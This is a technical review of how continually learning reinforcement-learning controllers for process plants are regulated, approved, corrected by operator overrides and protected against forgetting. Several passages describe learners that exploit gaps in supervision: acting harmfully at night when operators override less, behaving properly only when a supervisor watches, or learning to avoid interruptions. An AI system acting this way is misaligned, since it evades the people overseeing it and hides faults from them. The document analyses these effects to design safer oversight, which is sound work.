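The EU AI Act normally requires a provider to have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* does not count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore define what nightly training may change and by how much, and would not need a new assessment for each version within those limits.

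The act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of these systems carry out the assessment without an outside body, so they also judge whether their own limits on learning are adequate. A controller can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that requires third-party assessment.

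The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 and narrowed its definition of a safety component. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that saves energy in an office cooling plant probably falls outside the definition, but one that sets chemical doses at a waterworks may fall within it, since a wrong dose could make the water unsafe.

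The amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products. Systems already in service by those dates come under the act only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which matters for municipal waterworks. It is less clear whether an older controller that retrains itself comes under the act. A recital of the original act treats a significant design change as equivalent to a substantial modification, but the older controller never had a first assessment in which its provider could have described the updates.

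Machinery is now covered separately. The European Union has instructed the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Safety standards and cyber-security guidance

Functional-safety standards are stricter, but they apply to the systems that protect the plant, such as trips. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by required reliability. For the upper three levels, its 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. This supports keeping online learning out of trips.

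Engineers have fewer standards to use for the controller itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial plants. Their own voluntary guidance advises sending an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. The agencies advise caution with systems that act directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is updating the control logic, they recommend that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state trigger mandatory human intervention.

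The agencies also recommend continuously updating models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment. This guidance is compatible with regular retraining, but not with installing new networks untested.

### Updates that could share one approval

The European rule on changes determined in advance suggests a practical compromise. Engineers could approve a training procedure once, together with limits on what it may produce, and let software check each version against those limits. On the column, the division might be:

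| Update | Approval |
|---|---|
| Nightly retraining with the same inputs, reward and constraints, within tested limits | Once, for six months |
| Return to a version that has passed a full trial | Once |
| Retraining that exceeds the tested limits | Each time |
| First retraining after new equipment or a new type of feed | Each time |
| New sensor, reward or learning algorithm | Each time |
| Wider setpoint limits or a relaxed constraint | Each time, with a hazard review |

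The limits on updates should apply to the difference from the last version people reviewed, because small nightly changes can add up even if each one passes its tests. For each candidate update, software could check that no setpoint differs from the reviewed version's by more than 0.5 points on a fixed set of stored states, then run the sensitivity tests and a closed-loop simulation. Operators would need training in the whole range of behaviour that the approval allows.

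As the plant changes, a good policy will eventually need to move beyond the limits. Retraining then stops producing acceptable versions, and engineers have to review a new reference version. This failure is a useful signal that the policy has changed substantially and needs human attention.

Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but struggled to list all the constraints in advance. Some of the rules the managers wrote conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The first approval of a class of updates should therefore include many concrete cases, and engineers should expect to revise it.

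Operators approved the use of BCOOLER, but its model could change every day, and new models were mostly accepted automatically. The plant followed the rule-based controller by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could act. If BCOOLER exceeded a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, or failed to produce an action, the plant returned to the rule-based controller until someone flipped the switch again.

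### Why a nightly signature is a weak safeguard

If comparing actions takes seven hours, reviewing every nightly version of the column's policy would take about 2,550 hours a year, more than one engineer's full working time. Nightly updates save only about 106 units a year more than monthly ones, roughly the cost of running the column for a day. If a plant requires a signature every night, reviewers will almost certainly spend much less than seven hours on each version.

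People also tend to accept advice from a machine that is usually right, which is called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Participants without a computer aid noticed 97% of certain important events, while those with a highly reliable aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, although accurate instruments contradicted them.

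Experts are also misled by wrong suggestions, though less often than novices. In an experiment Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Both experiments tested quick individual judgements. An engineer reviewing a policy has more time and can run further tests, but has less direct evidence of the right answer.

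Bad updates are probably rare, which makes it harder for engineers to stay attentive. Suppose 1% of nightly versions are bad, and automatic tests flag 80% of the bad versions and 5% of the good ones. Over a year the engineer sees about 21 flags, only 3 of them real. After a run of false alarms, the engineer may start approving flagged versions too. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to compare the numbers of false and true alarms. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, though they give no data on how often this happens.

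Software can block flagged versions by default, so the old policy keeps running if a tired or hurried reviewer does nothing. Engineers can spend a day each month on a proper comparison with the reference version and save the ten-week trial for changes outside the approved class. Reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the automatic score.

Engineers could also test how well reviewers catch faulty updates by occasionally submitting a candidate with a known fault, such as a network that ignores the steam setpoint, without telling the reviewers. Software would block its installation even if a reviewer approved it. If reviewers approve half of these candidates, their approval of a real update is weak evidence that it is safe.

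## Operator overrides as protection and as training data

After an approved policy takes control of the plant, operators can still override it by blocking an action or entering their own. An override stops the policy's action immediately. It also leaves a record that can help train later versions, because someone who knows the plant has rejected that action in that state.

An override protects the plant only if the operator notices the problem in time. An operator who checks the distillation column's temperature every half hour may see little sign of six wrong steam increases, because most of their effect is still to come.

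### What an override can mean

| Reason | Example on the column | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The temperature is nearing its limit | Penalise the action in similar states and look for a missing constraint |
| Inefficiency | The policy uses more steam than the product needs | Compare the measured costs of the two settings |
| Planned maintenance | A pump will stop in an hour | Add the maintenance schedule to the policy's inputs |
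| Distrust | The operator cannot see why the policy made an unusual move | Have an engineer review the move |
| Habit | This shift has always kept steam below 60% | Find out whether the habit has a reason, then test it |

Overrides made for different reasons can look the same in the control system's log, which may show only that the policy output 62% steam and the operator entered 58%. If training treats every override as a sign of danger, the policy may learn to avoid 62% because an operator once overrode it when a pump was due for maintenance. Operators therefore need to record the reason, which they can choose from a short menu after the plant is steady again.

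### Imitating the correction

The simplest way to learn from an override is to copy the operator's action. With ordinary behaviour cloning, however, small errors take the policy into states that the expert's records don't cover, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm runs the partly trained policy, collects the right action from an expert for the states it reaches, and retrains the policy on all the expert's answers so far.

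In some versions of DAgger, a weighted coin toss determines at every step whether the expert or the policy is in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this works badly with people. A driver whose steering only sometimes affects the car experiences something like a delay and may start to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the driver takes over when the car seems unsafe and keeps control until it is safe again. Training then fits the policy to the driver's actions during these takeovers.

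Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Its policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and behaviour cloning each had one collision, but DAgger left the road once and behaviour cloning left it six times. The test used only five obstacle layouts, so Kelly and colleagues treat it as a reason for more testing.

They also used takeovers to set a warning threshold, which doesn't depend on imitation. They recorded how much an ensemble of networks disagreed at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, collisions were 12 times as frequent when the car started in states above the threshold. On a plant, a similar threshold could help decide when the incumbent controller should take over.

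A controller that imitates operators' corrections works only as well as those corrections. Kelly and colleagues add that their method is unsuitable where people cannot quickly recognise danger and react. That could rule out using it on a column with a 10-minute dead time, unless operators can see a forecast.

### Treating the override as a penalty

Operators can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. A safety driver is right to brake hard just before a collision, but the car should learn to slow down earlier. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only the decision to intervene, regardless of the quality of the correction. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to cause as few interventions as possible.

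In one simulated walking task, a good policy scores 100. With an expert that scored only about 20, RLIF reached 103, while DAgger and HG-DAgger both reached about 12. On a real robot arm, with a person supervising, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate.

The method depends on people intervening at the right times. In the walking task, the simulated expert usually intervened when its own action was clearly better according to a separate value function. When it intervened at random, the score fell from 103 to 19. Overrides for planned maintenance also have little to do with the quality of the controller's actions, so engineers should leave them out of the penalty.

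On the column, an operator may override the controller because of a move it made an hour earlier. The value function can assign the penalty to that move if the state includes recent setpoints.

### Ranking the operator's action above the rejected one

An override provides a comparison as well as a warning. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train the value network directly on it:

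Q(s, human action) → +1,  Q(s, rejected action) → −1.

For the executed action in every record, training also moves Q(s, a) towards γ max Q(s′, a′), with no reward term. This spreads the labels to earlier states, so an action that leads towards approved behaviour gains value. If an operator replaces 62% steam with 58%, the network learns to prefer 58% in that state, but it does not learn how much money the difference is worth.

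Peng and colleagues first considered a simpler scheme that gave a reward of +1 for human actions. The policy learned to drive badly all the time, because the person then kept taking over and earning the reward.

Their final method completed 86% of test drives in a simulator after 40,000 training steps, with a person in control for 37% of those steps. The same base algorithm, trained without a person, completed 70% after a million steps. Supervised training involved about 77 crashes and unsupervised training about 1,740, but the rates per thousand steps were similar, at 1.9 and 1.7, so supervised training had fewer crashes because it was shorter. An unsupervised car probably crashes more often in its first 40,000 steps than later, so supervision may still have made those steps safer.

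In another driving simulator, adding randomness to the policy's actions cut its success rate from 73% to 20%. The people supervising it said the car often swerved back and forth, which made it hard for them to react in time. Plant operators could have the same trouble with exploration, so the display should mark deliberate trials to distinguish them from faults.

### Keeping corrections in a separate buffer

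As a policy improves, operators override it less often, so overrides become a small share of the recorded data. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called HIL-SERL. It keeps two buffers, one for demonstrations and human corrections and another for all data from online training, including the corrections. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer and updates the value network with the task's real reward, so the policy can become better than the human operator.

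HIL-SERL's policies reached a 100% success rate on assembly and handling tasks, most after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data succeeded between 2% and 95% of the time.

Suppose operators make 12 of the column's 288 decisions in a day. If the special buffer holds only those 12 records, training samples each of them about 25 times as often as an ordinary record. This helps the policy retain a rare correction, but it gives the same extra weight to overrides made out of habit.

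Luo, Xu and colleagues also warn against repeatedly letting a person finish the task in one long intervention, because the network then overestimates values. Suppose a bad steam move would incur a penalty of 50, but an operator rescues the column with a penalty of only 1. The records then show a small penalty for the move, which is accurate only if someone is there to rescue the column or the policy has learned to do so itself.

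### Newer methods for imperfect corrections

Research since 2025 has increasingly treated human corrections as imperfect. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed about 40,000 steps of human intervention and found that the corrections were worse than human demonstrations and did not consistently improve the situation. In the same states, the final policy preferred actions at least as good as the human ones. One reason may be that people cannot see the whole policy, so they sometimes correct it with a different strategy.

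*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns from imperfect corrections without having to match them. On real robot tasks, it reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first learns a reference action and its value from successful human experience. It then lowers the value of up to ten policy actions that preceded each takeover, so they rank below the reference action. The policy can choose freely among actions close to what people have done, but training pulls it back if it goes further. On five robot tasks, the policy reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes and finished at 92% to 100%.

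Both features would need adjusting for a plant. Ten actions covered one second on the robot but would cover 50 minutes on the column, less than half its settling time. And if operators never use more than 60% steam, keeping the policy close to human actions could prevent it from trying 64%.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows the person a forecast of what the policy is about to do. If the person takes over, training also applies the preference for the human action to the predicted future states. Such a forecast would help column operators act before the temperature responds, but if it were wrong, training would apply the preference to states that never occur.

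*UniIntervene* (2026) reduces the work of supervision by training a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and to suggest a correction based on past interventions. On a plant, such a model would inherit any bias in the old overrides, so it could not replace an independent check.

### Human preferences for a simulated bioreactor

Robots and cars respond to a correction within seconds, so success with them is limited evidence for process plants. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) gives a chemical example, though without live overrides. Its controller sets the feed to a simulated reactor that makes penicillin in batches. The concentration of microorganisms must stay below 3.7 mol per litre so that they get enough oxygen.

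Researchers at the Technical University of Dortmund trained a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller and deliberately left it room for improvement. They cut simulated runs into 350 ten-minute segments, and a process expert compared segments in pairs and chose the better one. The researchers turned some of the expert's habits into automatic rules, which decided the clearer cases. They collected 2,133 comparisons in total.

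A reward network learned to predict these choices from

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives the two segments. If R₁ is higher by 1, the predicted chance of choosing segment 1 is 73%. The researchers fine-tuned the controller with this learned reward, with a hand-written one and with a hybrid of the two. They also tried direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), which adjusts the policy to fit the preferences without a reward network.

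Each fine-tuned row below gives the best return among the controllers trained that way, over 100 simulated batches:

| Controller | Average return | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 116.2 | 0 |
| Network before fine-tuning | 96.4 | 3 |
| Learned reward, 10-minute segments | 106.8 | 0 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.9 | 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.1 | 0 |
| Learned reward, 5-minute segments | 101.7 | 0 |
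| Learned reward, 20-minute segments | 111.5 | 283 |
| Learned reward, mixed lengths | 108.4 | 0 |
| DPPO | 112.2 | 1,857 |

Fine-tuning on human preferences clearly improved the weak controller. The ranking of the three rewards is much less certain, because the differences are small and each result is the best of 25 training runs. None of the fine-tuned controllers matched the original predictive controller.

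Segment length affected safety. The expert's choice marked a whole segment as worse without identifying when the violation occurred, so long segments made the limit less clear. Long segments also showed more of the future, which led the expert to favour fast growth. DPPO learned from the predictive controller to run close to the limit, but small errors took it slightly over. Its violations averaged only 0.016 mol per litre but occurred in about 12% of all time steps. A plant should therefore enforce known limits directly and use preferences for trade-offs that are harder to write down.

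### A 60% steam cap in the log

Suppose the column needs about 60% steam in cold weather. The policy often proposes 64%, and operators usually cap it at 60%. They base this decision on a laboratory report of whether the feed is heavy or light, which the policy does not receive.

With light feed, 64% is safe and earns 8.6 units over the next 2 hours. With heavy feed, the column is only 3 °C below its limit at 60%. Going from 60% to 64% adds 3.2 °C, which exceeds the limit and spoils product, so the column earns only 5 units. At 60%, it earns 8.3 units with either feed.

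The policy proposes 64% a hundred times. The feed is heavy in 80 cases, and operators cap the steam in all of them. They let the other 20 proposals through. The network then estimates the value of 64% as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Earnings at 64% |
|---|---|
| The log stores the proposed action | 8.36 |
| The log stores the executed action | 8.60 |
| True average without operators | 5.72 |

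Both logs make the 64% action look better than the 60% action, although 64% is much worse when nobody intervenes. If the log stores the proposed action, the results of the 80 cases that operators corrected to 60% are recorded under 64%. If it stores the executed action, each record is accurate, but 64% appears only in cases that operators knew were safe.

Adding the laboratory report to the policy's inputs fixes part of the problem. A network trained on executed actions can then learn that 64% earns 8.6 with light feed. It has no data on 64% with heavy feed, so its estimate there is a guess. The log needs both the proposed and the executed action so that training can penalise rejected proposals, as it does when a move limiter clips a setpoint. A limiter always clips in the same way, whereas operators' decisions also depend on what they know and whether they are watching.

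If operators capped all 100 proposals out of habit, every executed action would be 60%. The plant would lose 0.3 units every 2 hours with light feed, and no one could detect the loss from the log.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses the same choice between executed and proposed actions more generally. Its results include Q-learning, whose update rule is behind many offline methods. When Q-learning receives the executed action, it learns the best policy for a plant without overrides. When it receives the proposed action, it can learn to treat the override as part of the plant's response. This is useful if a valve always sticks at 60%, but dangerous if the override depends on an operator who may be away from the desk.

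### Bias in override records

When operators block an action, there is no record of what it would have done. If they were wrong to block it, the mistake can't be found in the data, and a policy trained on their corrections will repeat it. The Dortmund comparisons avoided this problem because the expert could see how both segments turned out. On a plant, engineers can simulate the blocked action or, if the margin allows, test a smaller version such as 61% steam.

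A missing override doesn't prove that the operator approved. Peng and colleagues treat every action that nobody blocks as acceptable, and they state that their method assumes the person is attentive throughout training. That assumption is plausible for an hour of simulated driving, but control-room operators also have to deal with alarms, phone calls and shift handovers. When intervention time falls, as it did at the crude oil unit, the reason may be better control, less attention or both.

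A policy penalized for operator overrides can learn to make harmful moves at times when operators pay less attention and override less often. Suppose a rapid steam move adds 0.3 units of reward through extra product but wears out equipment, which the reward does not count. Training subtracts 1 unit for each override, and operators override 60% of these moves by day and 10% at night. The expected reward for the move is then 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 units by day and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 at night, so the policy learns to make it only at night. Removing the clock from the policy's inputs may not help, because outdoor temperature also indicates the time of day.

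Engineers can divide the penalty by the chance that operators would catch the move, which makes it 1.67 units by day and 10 at night. The expected penalty is then 1 unit at any hour. To estimate the chance of a catch, they can review a random sample of actions from every shift, including actions that nobody overrode. Adding equipment wear to the reward would be better.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated a similar effect in a problem with three states. A learner chose between a simulated task and a more valuable real one. Both had a flaw in the reward that it could exploit. Before the real task, a supervisor simulated the policy and stopped it if it exploited the flaw. One algorithm learned to choose the simulated task, where nobody intervened. Another behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw in the real task and kept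 getting stopped, which Langlois and Everitt consider arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

### Learners that interruptions do not affect

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong examined which algorithms can learn a task without learning to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, staff shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for trying to carry a box to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to bring boxes in.

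They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. A related algorithm, Sarsa, does not. The difference lies in their targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, actual next action).

If an operator is about to cut the steam to 40%, Sarsa includes the low value of that cut in its estimate for the preceding action. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, whatever the operator does. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the operator's action.

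The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions may become almost certain, but only slowly enough that these trials continue. A permanent 60% cap on steam breaks this condition because 64% steam is never tried. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also notes that the result for Q-learning depends on exploration. The proof further assumes a finite number of states and a separate value for each state and action, so it does not cover neural networks.

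Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, among those that are not safely interruptible without changes.

Making a controller unaffected by interruptions also conflicts with having it learn from them. RLIF penalizes overrides to make the policy avoid them, so interruptions affect what Q-learning learns once that penalty enters the reward. Engineers could avoid this conflict by training the policy on the real operating reward and executed actions, and using the reasons for overrides to correct the constraints, inputs and reward. This takes more work than an automatic penalty but gives the policy less incentive to exploit gaps in supervision.

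Orseau and Armstrong point out that planned interruptions may require a different solution, because a learner should prepare for them. If maintenance will stop a pump at 2 p.m., the column's policy should lower the tank levels beforehand, which it can do only if the schedule is one of its inputs.

### What the log must contain

| Entry | Why training needs it |
|---|---|
| Measurements and recent setpoints at the time | They define the state in which the operator intervened |
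| Proposed action and policy version | They identify what the operator rejected |
| Executed action, read back from the control system | It caused the plant's response |
| Who was in control at each decision | It separates the policy's results from a rescue |
| Start and end of the override | They show which earlier moves could have caused it |
| Reason, including "unknown" | It separates danger from maintenance or habit |
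| Information that the policy did not have | It may explain the decision and suggest a new input |
| Whether anyone was monitoring the policy | It shows whether a missing override means anything |
| Later measurements and costs | They show how the correction turned out |

Some control schemes blend actions instead of replacing them. Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, runs a learning controller beside PID loops on a simulated fuel-cell plant and applies a weighted average of their actions. The learner's weight rises and falls with its performance. If the policy outputs 64% steam, the PID loop outputs 58% and the policy has a weight of one quarter, the plant receives 59.5%. The log then needs to include both outputs, the weight and the final setpoint.

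If no reason was recorded for an override, engineers can still use the executed action and its result to learn how the plant responds. They should not treat the override as evidence that the rejected action was bad until someone has asked the operator or reviewed the case.

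## Forgetting how to handle rare conditions

A column's control policy matters most during start-ups, feed changes, equipment trips and extreme weather, but almost none of its training data comes from these events. A policy retrained every night on ordinary operation can lose its ability to respond to them, a problem known in machine learning as catastrophic forgetting. The loss will not show up in data from ordinary operation.

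### How common data overwrite rare responses

Suppose the distillation column starts up twice a year and each start-up takes six hours. At one decision every 5 minutes, start-ups produce 144 of the year's roughly 105,000 records, or 0.14%. A training batch of 256 records drawn at random from the whole year contains 0.35 start-up records on average, and about 70% of batches contain none. A replay buffer that keeps only the last 30 days contains no start-up records about five-sixths of the time.

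A neural network uses many of the same weights in every state. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on. A policy with a single weight k shows how this could happen on the column:

steam = 50 + k(87 − T),

where T is the temperature in °C. In steady operation T stays within 1 °C of 87, so raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the steam setpoint by at most 0.1 points. Noise in the data could easily cause such a change. But when the column starts up at 37 °C, the same change raises the steam from 60% to 65%, which might send vapour up the column fast enough to flood it with liquid. The steady records contain no cold column, so nothing in them pushes k back.

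A real network has thousands of weights and could in principle use different ones for different conditions. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to park a simulated car in four kinds of space, one after another. The network relied largely on the same first-layer weights for all four, whereas separate networks, each trained on one kind, relied on different weights. Engineers also can't easily predict which skills are at risk. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between tasks.

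Gil and colleagues let new experience displace the historical data in the algae pond controller's buffer so that the policy would reflect the current time of year. Over a longer period, however, the summer records could disappear before the next summer. A week-long trial could not show whether that matters.

The pond's reward also gives large upsets relatively little weight. It is −log(e² + ε), where e is the pH error and ε is a tiny constant. An increase in error from 0.1 to 1 lowers the reward about as much as an increase from 0.01 to 0.1. With a squared-error reward, the first increase would lower it 100 times as much as the second. Gil and colleagues wanted to keep events such as sensor calibrations from destabilising the controller, but the formula also reduces the influence of real but rare upsets.

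### Skills lost before they are needed

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which a policy reaches some states only late in training. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and then push an object around a wall. The policy could already do the last two stages and had to learn the first two.

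While the pre-trained policy practised the first two stages, it forgot the others. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero, although it still favoured the correct action in some states. It eventually relearned the stage in a different way, but overall it did no better than a policy trained from scratch. Larger networks did not prevent the forgetting, which was worse when the policy had more to learn before reaching the familiar stages.

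For the column, months of steady operation are like the early stages, and a start-up is like the late ones. The robot could fail thousands of times while it relearned, but the column's policy would have to get the next start-up right.

A policy can keep its old skills and still improve. Wołczyk and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy for NetHack, a computer game set in a multi-level dungeon. The policy initially scored about 5,000. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, while fine-tuning with protection against forgetting raised its score above 10,000.

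The NetHack policy also lost its ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment later. Plants also take precautions whose benefits come later. For example, a waterworks might keep spare tank capacity for storms, which costs a little every day but is needed only twice a year. If the policy trains only on dry weeks, the data will include the cost of the spare capacity but not the benefit.

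Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a replay buffer helps. They trained controllers to park a simulated car, first in perpendicular spaces, then in two kinds of diagonal space and in parallel spaces, for 500,000 steps per task. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost most of its perpendicular parking skill when the next task began. Soft actor-critic, which learns from data stored in a replay buffer, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer held a million records, so by then new data had displaced half of those from perpendicular parking.

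When the four tasks alternated at random, each algorithm learned them about as well as when trained on each one separately. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks and forgot because the old data had disappeared. An algorithm that learned a model of the environment forgot the tasks about as quickly as PPO did.

Storage should not be a problem for the column, because a million records would cover nine and a half years. However, if the buffer kept every record, only 0.14% would come from start-ups, and many of the ordinary records would describe the column when it was cleaner or dirtier than it is now.

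### Fine-tuning without the old data

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without any offline data. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of conservative and implicit Q-learning fell to nearly zero and did not recover. The researchers then ran Cal-QL with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% offline data in each batch. The value network's error on offline data was larger when they used less of it, but its error on new data stayed small in every case.

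Engineers normally monitor a plant's network by checking its error on recent data. That error can be very low even while the network becomes less accurate under other conditions.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a policy without the old data. They ran it unchanged for the first 5,000 steps to collect new data, then trained it with an ordinary online algorithm. Performance still dropped at first but soon recovered, and the method usually learned faster than those that kept the old data. On a real robot arm, it raised the success rate at inserting a peg from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes. They also found that continuing to train on the old data slowed later progress.

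These results do not justify discarding a plant's start-up records. The robot repeated one task, so its new data covered everything it needed to do. On the column, 5,000 steps would take 17 days, which would probably not include a start-up. Zhou and colleagues report that the policy retained what it had learned about the states it met during fine-tuning and may have forgotten only irrelevant information about other states. On the column, that information could include how to start up. Engineers could smooth the first updates with the fixed period and discard most of the old records of steady operation, while keeping the rare ones.

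Li, Ni and colleagues' three-regimes rule for choosing between old records and the old policy is based on average performance, so it does not determine which rare records to keep.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. A policy with this problem could not adapt to fouling or a new feed, even with plenty of informative records.

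*Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process* (Soesanto, 2024), a University of Alberta thesis, reports a possible case of forgetting. It uses a detailed simulation of a vessel that separates bitumen, a heavy oil, from sand. One policy first learned to imitate a model predictive controller and then trained online. Its reward started higher than an untrained policy's, but soon fell and never reached the level achieved by training from scratch.

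Soesanto attributes this to loss of plasticity, but the reward curve is also consistent with other causes. For example, imitation trains only the policy, so the value network may have guided it poorly at first. Policies pre-trained in two other ways did not have this problem and kept improving online. One was trained to produce whole runs that a second network could not distinguish from the predictive controller's, and the other was trained in a simulator learned from data.

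Training order can also matter. When Nolle and colleagues started with parallel parking, the hardest task, their algorithms did worse on the other three tasks than when they started with perpendicular parking.

Engineers can check for loss of plasticity by occasionally training a new network on the same buffer. If the new network predicts recent results much better than the old one, they should consider switching to it. The new network will have learned nothing about start-ups unless the plant has kept records of them.

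### A simulated plant with nine operating modes

The bitumen simulation also tested whether one policy can handle several operating modes. It combined three grades of ore with three production rates. Adding the same amount of water moved the boundary between bitumen and sand almost twice as fast in the quickest mode as in the slowest. Model predictive control needed a different model for each ore grade. When it used the low-grade model on high-grade ore, its error in controlling the boundary was 2.7 times as large as with the high-grade model, and its control moves fluctuated.

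A single learned policy worked across all the grades, although it had no direct measurement of the ore and had to infer the grade from other readings. It tracked the setpoints less accurately than model predictive control but made smoother control moves.

Like random alternation in the parking task, this shows that one network can store responses to many modes, but not that it would retain its response to a mode that did not occur for months. Soesanto changed the ore grade and production rate at random every hour, or about 44,000 times in five simulated years. The column would start up only ten times in the same period.

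Even in this simulation, the policy trained to imitate whole runs handled rare events poorly. It reacted slowly to sudden changes in ore grade, and the boundary level spiked. Soesanto suggests that the second network treated these spikes as normal responses to a new setpoint. A policy can therefore fail to learn a rare response during pre-training, before fine-tuning could make it forget.

During the equivalent of five years of online training, the policy from the learned simulator caused about 95 process trips. When the predictive controller served as a fixed backup and took over at the alarm limits, the average fell to about zero, though the backup had to intervene roughly 1,560 times. This kind of backup doesn't forget because it doesn't learn, but it must be able to handle the rare condition itself.

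### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | How it protects a rare response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of each batch | Includes rare records in every update | Can overfit to a few old events |
| Penalty on changing important weights | Holds the weights that the response uses | Slows other learning |
| Matching the old policy on stored rare states | Discourages new actions in those states | Preserves the old policy's mistakes |
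| Separate policy for each mode | Avoids sharing weights between modes | Leaves little data for each and requires handovers |
| No learning from uninformative data | Stops noise from moving the weights | Delays adaptation |
| Rare-event tests before release | Blocks a version that has lost the response | Needs a simulator and does not repair the policy |

Replay has the most consistent support. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports that mixing new experience with replayed old experience almost eliminated forgetting. On the column, reserving 10% of each batch for start-ups would raise the average number of start-up samples per batch from 0.35 to about 26.

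Training would keep reusing the same few start-ups. Five years of operation provide 720 start-up records. If nightly training used 1,000 batches, it would use each of those records about 36 times and each ordinary record less than once. The network might memorise ten particular start-ups without learning to handle others. If start-up records made up 2% of each batch, each would be used about seven times a night. Engineers would also have to remove start-up records that no longer apply after an equipment change.

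Elastic weight consolidation protects weights instead of data. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's old behaviour depends on it. In the one-weight policy, k affects the steam 50 times as much at 37 °C as at 86 °C, and squaring that effect makes F 2,500 times as large. If engineers calculate F from start-up records, the penalty therefore holds k firmly in place. But if fouling means that steady operation now needs a higher k, the penalty also prevents that improvement.

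The method needs no old records during fine-tuning, but its results are weak. In the 2026 parking tests, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points without the penalty and 76 points with the penalty at its best settings. Wołczyk and colleagues found that the penalty worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but consistently worse than other remedies.

They had more success with matching the old policy's actions on stored states. Training adds the term

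average over stored states s of KL(π_old(s) ‖ π_new(s)),

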